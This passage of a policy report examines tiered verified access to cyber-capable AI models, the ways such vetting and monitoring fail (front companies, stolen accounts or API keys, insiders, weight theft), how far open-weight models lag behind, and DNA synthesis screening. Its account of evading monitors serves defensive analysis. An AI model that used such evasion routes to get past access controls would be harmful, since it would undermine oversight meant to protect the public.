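| Anthropic Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations of many sizes, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of finding flaws |
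| Anthropic Red Team Access | The above, plus authorised break-in tests | Organisations only |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Testing systems that lives or markets depend on, such as power grids | A small group, reviewed with the US government |

NexPanama's *Anthropic lanza una ampliación del programa de verificación cibernética*, a Spanish version of the announcement, adds that Red Team customers may test only systems they are authorized to test. Anthropic still blocks them in real time from some actions, including deploying ransomware and damaging physical systems.

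Anthropic also compared the tiers by running 50 attempts at offensive tasks with Claude Opus 5.5. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ciberseguridad*, a Spanish-language news report, Defense Access blocked 46 of them at some point, while Red Team Access blocked none and the model completed 34. At least in Anthropic's own test, the tiers differ greatly in what they block, so the decision to admit a customer to the upper one matters a great deal.

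Anthropic retains customers' data to watch for abuse. For Mythos, it keeps the data for 30 days by default, though it makes exceptions for some customers and is preparing a system that would let organisations store the records themselves. Retention can deter the defenders who handle the most sensitive data. The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model* reports that India's national cyber agency, CERT-In, obtained Mythos but has run only small experiments because it is reluctant to send sensitive government data to an outside company's servers.

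Verified users may also have offensive purposes. The same article relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency use Mythos for offensive operations. OpenAI's terms for its government tier prohibit offensive operations. A developer that advertises that it checks users' purposes should say which purposes it accepts, including from governments.

On 1 December 2026, Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to verified cyber teams in the US public sector through an Amazon government cloud service, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Running the model in a government cloud may ease worries like CERT-In's for American agencies, but not for anyone else.

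Much less information is available about verification in the life sciences. Quick Online Tips says that vetted life-science researchers can use Mythos without certain biology safeguards, but it gives no criteria for vetting them. Verification has some advantages in biology, because many laboratories already hold biosafety approvals that a developer could check. But credentials are weaker evidence that a user is safe when the people who might misuse the model are professionals. The cases of possible weapons research that Anthropic disclosed in September involved working researchers. Some people like them could probably prove that they have a university post and a laboratory, so a scheme for biology would have to examine the user's project as well as the user.

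### The exposure multiplier

How much does restricting access reduce the danger? Anterola and colleagues represent the answer with a number they call an exposure scalar, which multiplies the harm expected from releasing the model publicly:

harm under restricted access = s × harm under public access

Public access has an s of 1, and open weights can have a higher value. For each kind of attacker, Anterola and colleagues break the number down as

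s = A × C × T × D + L

A is the attacker's access, C is how much of the capability the safeguards leave intact, T is how much use the attacker can make of it, and D is the chance that monitoring fails to detect the attacker. L is leakage by other routes. Their values for three of their five attacker levels are as follows.

| Release | Low-skill attackers | Mid-level criminals | State-level attackers |
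|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Public | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Public, with safety filters | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Trusted users only | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.09 |
| Internal use only | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

Anterola and colleagues call these values uncited assumptions and targets for an audit. None of them was measured, but the pattern is plausible. A low-skill criminal rarely passes an identity check, so A is 0.01 for that group. A is close to 1 for a state, which can pose as a legitimate customer.

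If leakage is small, they also assume that attackers who have passed the check cause only about a tenth of the harm they could cause with public access. Dividing s by A leaves the other three terms, which together come to about 0.1 for the low-skill criminal and 0.09 for the state. A reduction that large may not hold for a model like GPT-5.6-Cyber. It complied with 95% of advanced requests, so C must be high, probably higher than for the public model. Monitoring and limits on use would have to provide all of the reduction.

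One estimate for a model at the level of Mythos Preview is that public access adds $67.9 billion of expected cyber harm a year and trusted access adds $0.32 billion. The reference level for comparison is $1 billion, adapted from a California law. To keep expected harm below $1 billion, an access scheme would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level.

About half of the trusted figure comes from mid-level criminals who break into companies. If their multiplier were 0.05 instead of 0.009, the total would rise to about $1.05 billion. Nobody outside the developers can currently say which value is closer to the truth. The completion and blocking rates that OpenAI and Anthropic highlight are evidence about C. An auditor would also need to know how many false applicants the developer admits, how often someone takes over an approved account, and how long misuse continues before anyone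 notices.

### How verified access fails

An identity check happens once, so someone who wrongly passes it can get help every time they ask, until monitoring catches them. A classifier that misses one of an attacker's requests can still block later ones.

Suppose 20,000 honest people and 200 attackers apply, and the check rejects 95% of the attackers and 5% of the honest applicants. The developer admits 19,000 honest users and ten attackers. Of the 1,190 people it rejects, 1,000 are honest. The ten attackers are too few to find by reviewing accounts at random, and a stricter check would reject even more honest people.

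False credentials are the hardest failure to detect from the records. An attacker who sets up a front company behaves consistently from the first day, so no change in behavior alerts the monitors. The best clue is a mismatch between the work the customer described and the systems it investigates. A contract that treats false information as a breach deters a real company, which has assets and a reputation to lose, much more than a fake one.

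A stolen account does produce a change, such as a login from an unfamiliar place or a hospital's security team asking about another organization's network. The chance that at least one account is stolen grows with the number of members. With 5,000 accounts, each with a 0.1% chance of being stolen in a year, it is over 99%. If hardware keys reduced the risk to 0.01% per account, it would still be 39%. OpenAI's members number in the thousands, so it should plan on losing some accounts. Hardware keys protect only the login. The approved credentials in OpenAI's contract include API keys, which programs use to reach the model and which a thief could copy from a badly protected computer.

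Insiders are people with genuine access who misuse it. A professional tester who attacks a company without permission leaves records that look like ordinary work. The developer usually can't tell the difference because it doesn't know which systems each customer may test, but the tester's employer does. OpenAI's terms give employers a reason to check, because they make customers responsible for all activity on their accounts and liable for claims that arise from misuse. Requiring customers to register the systems they are authorised to test would help more, because monitors could then flag work on anything else.

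Restricting access to verified users fails if someone steals the model's weights. The thief can run the model on other machines, so the developer has no account to close and no record of use, and may learn of the theft only from its own security logs or when copies start to circulate. Losing a specialised cyber model is particularly bad because it refuses few requests. Filtering would still offer some protection after a theft, which is a reason to remove knowledge that hardly any honest user needs instead of restricting it to verified users.

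### Researchers and defenders left out

Verification also fails when it shuts out legitimate users, and much of this goes unrecorded because people who expect to be rejected don't apply. Wybitul warns that certificates available only in some countries would exclude researchers elsewhere, and suggests manual approval for them. He also points out that linking real names to requests creates a risk of surveillance. A leak of Daybreak's records, for example, might reveal which weaknesses an organisation had found in its own systems but not yet fixed.

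Governments can also restrict access, so a defender outside the United States can suddenly lose a tool even after satisfying the developer's requirements. In June 2026, US authorities blocked access to Mythos 5 on national security grounds (Deccan Chronicle, *US Authorizes Limited Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*, 2026). *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that companies such as Cisco kept an earlier preview while ENISA, the European Union's cyber agency, lost access. By 27 June, the US had let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to trusted defenders but was still restricting Fable 5 (Constantin, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*, 2026).

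ENISA later gained access to OpenAI's models and used them to find four flaws in software that EU institutions rely on, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. In a wider review with several models, software maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95% of them. According to unwire.hk, some participants in Anthropic's pilot reported at least 129,000 confirmed flaws between April and July. Anthropic hasn't published how serious those flaws were or how many have been fixed.

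The case for sharing a restricted capability is strongest in cybersecurity because defenders need to perform the restricted step themselves. A security team has to find a flaw before repairing it, and often has to show that an attack would work before anyone will fund the repair. Biologists developing vaccines also need some dangerous knowledge, but a vaccine takes far longer to reach people than most software repairs do, so a few weeks without the best model matter less.

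Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders have met high refusal rates across frontier models. The Vanguard USA says some researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse off than attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. They are right about any step an open-weight model can already do, because the restriction then hinders only people who obey the rules, and the developer should lift it. For other steps, attackers mostly lack the capability too, and the researchers' real complaint is that they are in the wrong access tier.

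Small organisations may be worse off than either group. They are often the easiest targets, and they have nobody to fill in the application. Anthropic says regional hospitals and local utilities can qualify for Defense Access, and it aims to answer within days. OpenAI is committing $1 billion through *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* to subsidised access, training and support for those who defend essential services. Money and quick approval should help, but someone still has to confirm and repair the flaws the model finds, and Anthropic expects that work to become the bottleneck.

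A developer can avoid some of this by distributing repairs instead of access. OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to prepare patches for 948 possible flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, which TechCrunch reported cost $1.2 million. Everyone who installs the accepted patches benefits, including people who would never pass a check or think to apply. This works for open-source software because OpenAI can read the code. For its private code, a bank or a power company would have to share the code with OpenAI or get access to the model.

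## Keeping a step closed as capabilities spread

Careful user vetting and an accurate classifier no longer protect a step once attackers can get the same help elsewhere. This happens when freely downloadable models catch up with the protected model, when training becomes cheap enough for many more developers to build such a model, when another developer reaches the capability and doesn't adopt the safeguards, or when somebody publishes the information attackers were missing.

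The developer's own records won't show any of this, because the classifier keeps blocking the same kinds of requests, and misuse may even seem to fall as attackers move to other models. The developer has to look outside its own service to find out whether the classifier still matters.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an earlier estimate of about three months in October 2025.

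In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short cyber tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, matched closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, also Chinese, matched one released five months before. On "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI tested only cyber skills and warned against drawing conclusions about other fields.

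Newer estimates concern GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on a cyber version of Epoch AI's index. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) put the same model about four months behind, according to *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* in The Straits Times.

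| Source | Date | Field | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| NIST, in The Straits Times | September 2026 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The last two rows describe the same model, so the choice of tests alone can change the estimated lag by two or three months. The estimates can also err in either direction. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, but AISI thinks it slightly underestimated open-weight models because it didn't try to get their best performance. A developer should probably plan for the short end of the range, since overestimating the lag means relying on a safeguard that has already stopped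 working.

None of these figures covers biology, and an average lag is weak evidence about any single step. In cyber offence, the step with the best case for guarding was finding and exploiting flaws, and the gap there seems to have narrowed quickly. In July, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the NIST centre that tests AI models, gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 on an exploit-building benchmark and Mythos Preview 57.2. By late September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that the next version could also build complete attacks by itself. According to The Straits Times, GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 12% of attempts in Anthropic's tests, compared with 14% for Mythos. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but it does not obviously benefit from reporting that its own lead had nearly gone.

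Other tests still show a wide gap. Irregular, an AI security firm, found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, while GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment. There may be no gap in finding flaws in ordinary web applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the planted flaws in each run, more than any of five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. The vendor that ran the test used its own system of agents, so the ranking might change with a different system.

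A frontier developer can therefore do little to restrict the search for ordinary flaws. It has lost most of its lead in building the kind of exploits AI could build in spring 2026, but it may still be able to restrict access to help with harder exploits and long attacks.

### When training gets cheaper

Developers keep finding ways to reach a given capability with less computing. Suppose training a model with the guarded capability costs $100 million today. The table shows how that cost would change if the computing needed fell by a factor of 3, 6 or 16 each year while the price of computing stayed the same.

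| Yearly fall | Computing needed after two years | Cost after two years | Time until it costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1/9 | $11 million | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 1/36 | $2.8 million | 2.6 years |
| 16 times | 1/256 | $390,000 | 1.7 years |

These rates are very uncertain, as is clear from the training figures that Epoch AI publishes beside its index. In May 2025, a version of DeepSeek-R1 matched the index score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was three months older, with about an eighth of the training compute. Later that year, DeepSeek-V3.2 came within a point of Grok 4, which was five months older, with less than a hundredth. Neither comparison gives a usable yearly rate. Epoch AI marks its figure for Grok 4 as speculative, the model trained with more compute may have used it inefficiently, and the other model may have learned from the output of better models. A rate for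 general capability may also be wrong for a particular skill.

The uncertainty affects the projected timing less than the projected cost. After two years, the highest and lowest costs in the table differ by a factor of 28, but the times until the run costs $1 million differ only by a factor of 2.5. Even with a poor estimate of the rate, a developer can decide whether to plan for a couple of years or for ten.

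Most attackers will never train such a model, because they can download one and pay only to run it. AISI estimated that a full-length run on its range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the closed models it resembled. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware match the performance of frontier models within a year.

Cheaper training mainly increases the number of developers who could release the capability. If each developer who can build it has an independent 10% chance of releasing it without an adequate safeguard, the chance that at least one does is 41% with five developers and 88% with 20.

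### Missing safeguards and published fixes

Z.ai uses some safeguards. It delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for extra safety testing, and CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most requests with a clearly stated malicious purpose. But GLM-5.2 never refused in ten longer tasks that involved building exploits, and it answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did. The biology test measured how readily the models answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. CAISI treats these results as the minimum level of compliance to expect, since users can remove an open-weight model's refusals.

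The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the safeguards on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, also didn't block exploit development. Kimi K3 couldn't complete the hardest levels of the exploit benchmark, so for now its limited ability protects those levels better than its safeguards do.

Published information can open a step even when every AI developer guards it. In software, defenders often publish the missing information, because a security fix shows where the flaw was. Attackers have long known this, but working backwards from a fix used to require scarce expertise. Anthropic writes that with frontier models "this bottleneck has largely fallen away".

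Open-weight models can now do this work too. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model produced working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. A classifier on a frontier model can't prevent this, but Mozilla could by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

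### Retesting the step

A developer that relies on a guard needs to retest the guarded step regularly. The baseline for each test should be the best help an attacker could get without defeating the guard: the strongest open-weight model with its refusals removed, a search tool, and whatever the guarded model still answers. If the guard is meant to stop novices, the test should include a novice, because a model that fails alone may succeed when a person corrects its mistakes.

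The tester should also start the weak model at the guarded step. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the cyber skill for the next step or couldn't sustain such a long task. An attacker could get around a problem with long tasks by dividing the work into shorter sessions, so a stall late in a long run doesn't prove that the step is hard.

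An annual test would be too infrequent. If open-weight models could catch up at any point in the year, the developer would find out six months late on average, which is about as long as the lag. Z.ai released versions of GLM-5 in February, April, June and August 2026, so testing each leading open-weight model when it comes out makes more sense.

The developer should decide beforehand what result would make it stop relying on the guard. In the invented attack from earlier, the frontier model raised the chance of completing the third step from 5% to 50%, and a perfect guard cut the chance of the whole attack from 25% to 2.5%. If a weak model could raise the chance of completing the third step to 25%, the same guard would only cut the chance of the whole attack to about 13%. The guard would have lost nearly half its value, and the developer might decide to stop relying on it at that point.

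Showing that a weak model is still below the limit takes more runs than testers often make. If a model fails all ten of its runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence, so ten runs can't show that the rate is under 25%. Thirty failures in thirty runs would put it below 10%.

The developer should fix the limit in advance because it will have reasons to reinterpret a bad result. For example, it may have told regulators or its own board that the guard keeps the model safe to sell. Once the weak model passes the limit, the developer should stop counting the guard as protection. It can then lift the restriction for honest users or, if the frontier model is still much better at harder versions of the step, restrict only those versions.

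The same tests help identify the next bottleneck, the step where an attacker with the weak model now fails. In cyber offence, that is probably either the hardest exploits or sustaining a long attack. In biology, practical skill may eventually stop being the bottleneck. *Risky Business*, a survey of trends from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, says that automated laboratories are removing the need for years of hands-on training and may allow AI-driven research without people within a decade. An attacker who no longer needed the skill would still need the materials, so physical controls on those would become more important.

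### Warning levels for single steps

Retesting shows when a guard has stopped being useful, but a developer also has to decide when a new one is needed. Thresholds such as CB-2 are a poor guide to this because they describe a complete weapons project. To conclude that a model has crossed the threshold, an assessor needs evidence covering nearly the whole project, which nobody can safely test, while a single uncertain part is enough to conclude that it hasn't.

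To address this problem, a June 2026 proposal would keep the existing thresholds as red lines and add warning levels below them, each tied to a particular bottleneck. The triggers would be measurable, such as how long people in an uplift trial take to finish a step, or how much an expert has to correct the model's work. Developers would commit to the triggers in advance. If a model met one, its developer would have to strengthen protections or justify leaving them unchanged.

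A published trigger for adding protections would have been useful for the 2026 models, because outsiders could have checked whether Anthropic acted when it had said it would. Anthropic added protections to Mythos 5 after judging that the model fell short of CB-2, so it was already acting on partial evidence, but at its own discretion.

The proposal doesn't specify any levels, and choosing them would be difficult. If a developer watched 20 steps, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 64% of its assessments would produce at least one false alarm, and it might learn to ignore alarms. Some true alarms would also matter little, as with the cell-growing task in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, so triggers belong on steps where few people succeed unaided.

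The right response also depends on which model trips the trigger. If a frontier model makes a hard step much easier, the developer should add a guard. If a weak model makes the step much easier, a guard on the frontier model no longer helps much, and the warning should go to people who can defend against the attack in some other way.

### What defenders can do with the time

A temporary guard is useful mainly because of what people do before it expires. In cybersecurity, they can find and repair flaws. Fasano and colleagues say that defenders in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had comparable models.

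Finding a flaw protects users only after someone fixes it and they install the fix. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) notes that most cyberattacks exploit known flaws that companies haven't yet patched. Security teams often have to test a patch before installing it in case it crashes their systems, and many patches require downtime.

A short delay can leave fewer systems exposed to attack. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an open-weight model will match the guarded one in five months. Defenders need two months to find and repair the flaws, and every two months after that, half of the systems still exposed install the repairs. When the open-weight model arrives, 35% of systems are still exposed. If the guard lasted two months longer, only 18% would be.

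The benefit is temporary, because new software brings new flaws and the next frontier model finds flaws the last one missed. After the Zero Energy results, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre said that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations", Help Net Security reports. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so an open-weight model would match it between January and April 2027 if the lag were four to seven months. AISI cautions that its figures don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the largest recent jumps, so matching Astra could take longer.

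### DNA synthesis screening

Protecting people from a pathogen takes longer than patching software, so in biology the time gained by keeping a step closed is more useful for setting up physical controls. The best-developed one is DNA synthesis screening, which doesn't depend on a model's safeguards. Companies that make DNA to order compare each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms, and may also check who the customer is. Trained staff then review suspicious orders.

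CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* treats safeguards on models and oversight of DNA synthesis as critical choke points. The two are unlikely to share a weakness, because different organisations run them.

Screening is fairly cheap. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) reports that the tools generally don't cost much and that the larger expense is paying skilled people to review ambiguous orders, which newer AI methods could reduce. AEI compares these costs with the trillions of dollars that COVID-19 cost the US economy. Many companies already screen, so the main argument for a legal requirement is that it would cover the rest, which might otherwise attract the customers who most need checking.

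Screening also has weaknesses. A customer can split an order among companies, just as a user can split a task among models. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* recommends looking for split orders centrally, combining checks on sequences with checks on customers, and making the rules mandatory and consistent between countries. CSIS adds that comparing orders with a list will probably miss some future threats created with AI, because they won't resemble anything on the list.

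Open-weight models could catch up before the law changes. Transformer describes executive orders by both President Biden and President Trump that made federal research money conditional on using companies that screen orders. That leaves out buyers who don't depend on federal money. The Belfer Center at Harvard recommends also requiring screening and customer verification for private orders of any sequence longer than 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA). According to Transformer, none of the necessary improvements is on track to be effective before high-risk AI models are widely available.

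### What experts expect safeguards to achieve

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti et al., 2025) provides the best available estimate of how far these measures would reduce biological risk. The study surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how various AI capabilities and safeguards would change that chance.

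Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the median answers from the experts.

| Scenario | Chance of such an epidemic in a year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with model safeguards and mandatory DNA screening | 0.4% |

The experts therefore expected the measures to remove about nine tenths of the added risk. The survey counted only epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths, so cutting the annual chance of one from 1.25% to 0.4% would prevent at least 850 deaths a year on average, or about 70 for each month the measures were in place. This is partly why even a short delay could be worthwhile in biology.

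However, the forecast doesn't show how much would remain if open-weight models caught up. The model safeguards in the 0.4% scenario included keeping frontier models closed and protecting them against jailbreaks. If an open-weight model offered the same help, those safeguards would mostly stop working. Because the 0.4% figure reflects both the safeguards and screening, it doesn't show what screening would achieve alone. The figure for screening alone would presumably be between 0.4% and 1.25%.

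The participants were also poor at predicting AI progress. Most thought AI wouldn't match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025. This is a reason not to treat the 0.4% figure as precise, though it doesn't prove they were wrong about epidemics, which depend on much more than a test score.

In a later study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters about the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. After seeing the results, most of them slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large outbreak in 2028, and their estimates moved closer together. They thought the chance of an outbreak would double if a future trial found that AI made people five times as likely to succeed. Such a result would be a natural trigger for one of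 the proposed warning levels.

### Does restriction slow down the defenders?

Everyone in this debate accepts that safeguards eventually stop working. They disagree about whether defenders become better prepared while a capability is restricted or only once defenders can use it.

Clem Delangue, who runs the AI platform Hugging Face, takes the second view. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend its systems when OpenAI's agents broke into them in 2026. He argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Others have used open-weight models to find flaws in working networks. Metz's *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* reports that the security company Tenzai used Z.ai's models to win a three-month contest to find such flaws. The experts Metz consulted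 expect more attacks soon, followed by better defences.

If they are right, restricting a capability may postpone that improvement along with the attacks. A hospital that hasn't seen what the new models can do has little reason to pay for faster patching, so it starts preparing only when an open-weight model with the same abilities is released, at the same time as its attackers.

Papadatos, whom The Next Web also quotes, calls Delangue's claim overstated and says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He points out that a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. This is a good reply, because when everyone gets early access, the people who can react fastest benefit most. That is also the reason for giving defenders access first, as Anthropic and OpenAI try to do.

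In cybersecurity, delaying the spread of a capability is worthwhile if defenders can use it while attackers can't, and if the resulting fixes reach organisations that never had access. A developer that restricts a model but gives almost no defenders access loses most of this benefit. Developers should probably also announce roughly when they expect open-weight models to catch up, so that organisations such as hospitals can plan for that date.

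The objection is weaker in biology. Governments can require DNA companies to screen their orders, and public health agencies can improve their monitoring, without giving the public a model that helps people make viruses. Some vaccine researchers need the restricted knowledge, but they are few enough for a developer to approve individually. The larger danger is that the guard makes the problem seem less urgent, so governments still haven't required screening by the time an open-weight model can provide the same help.
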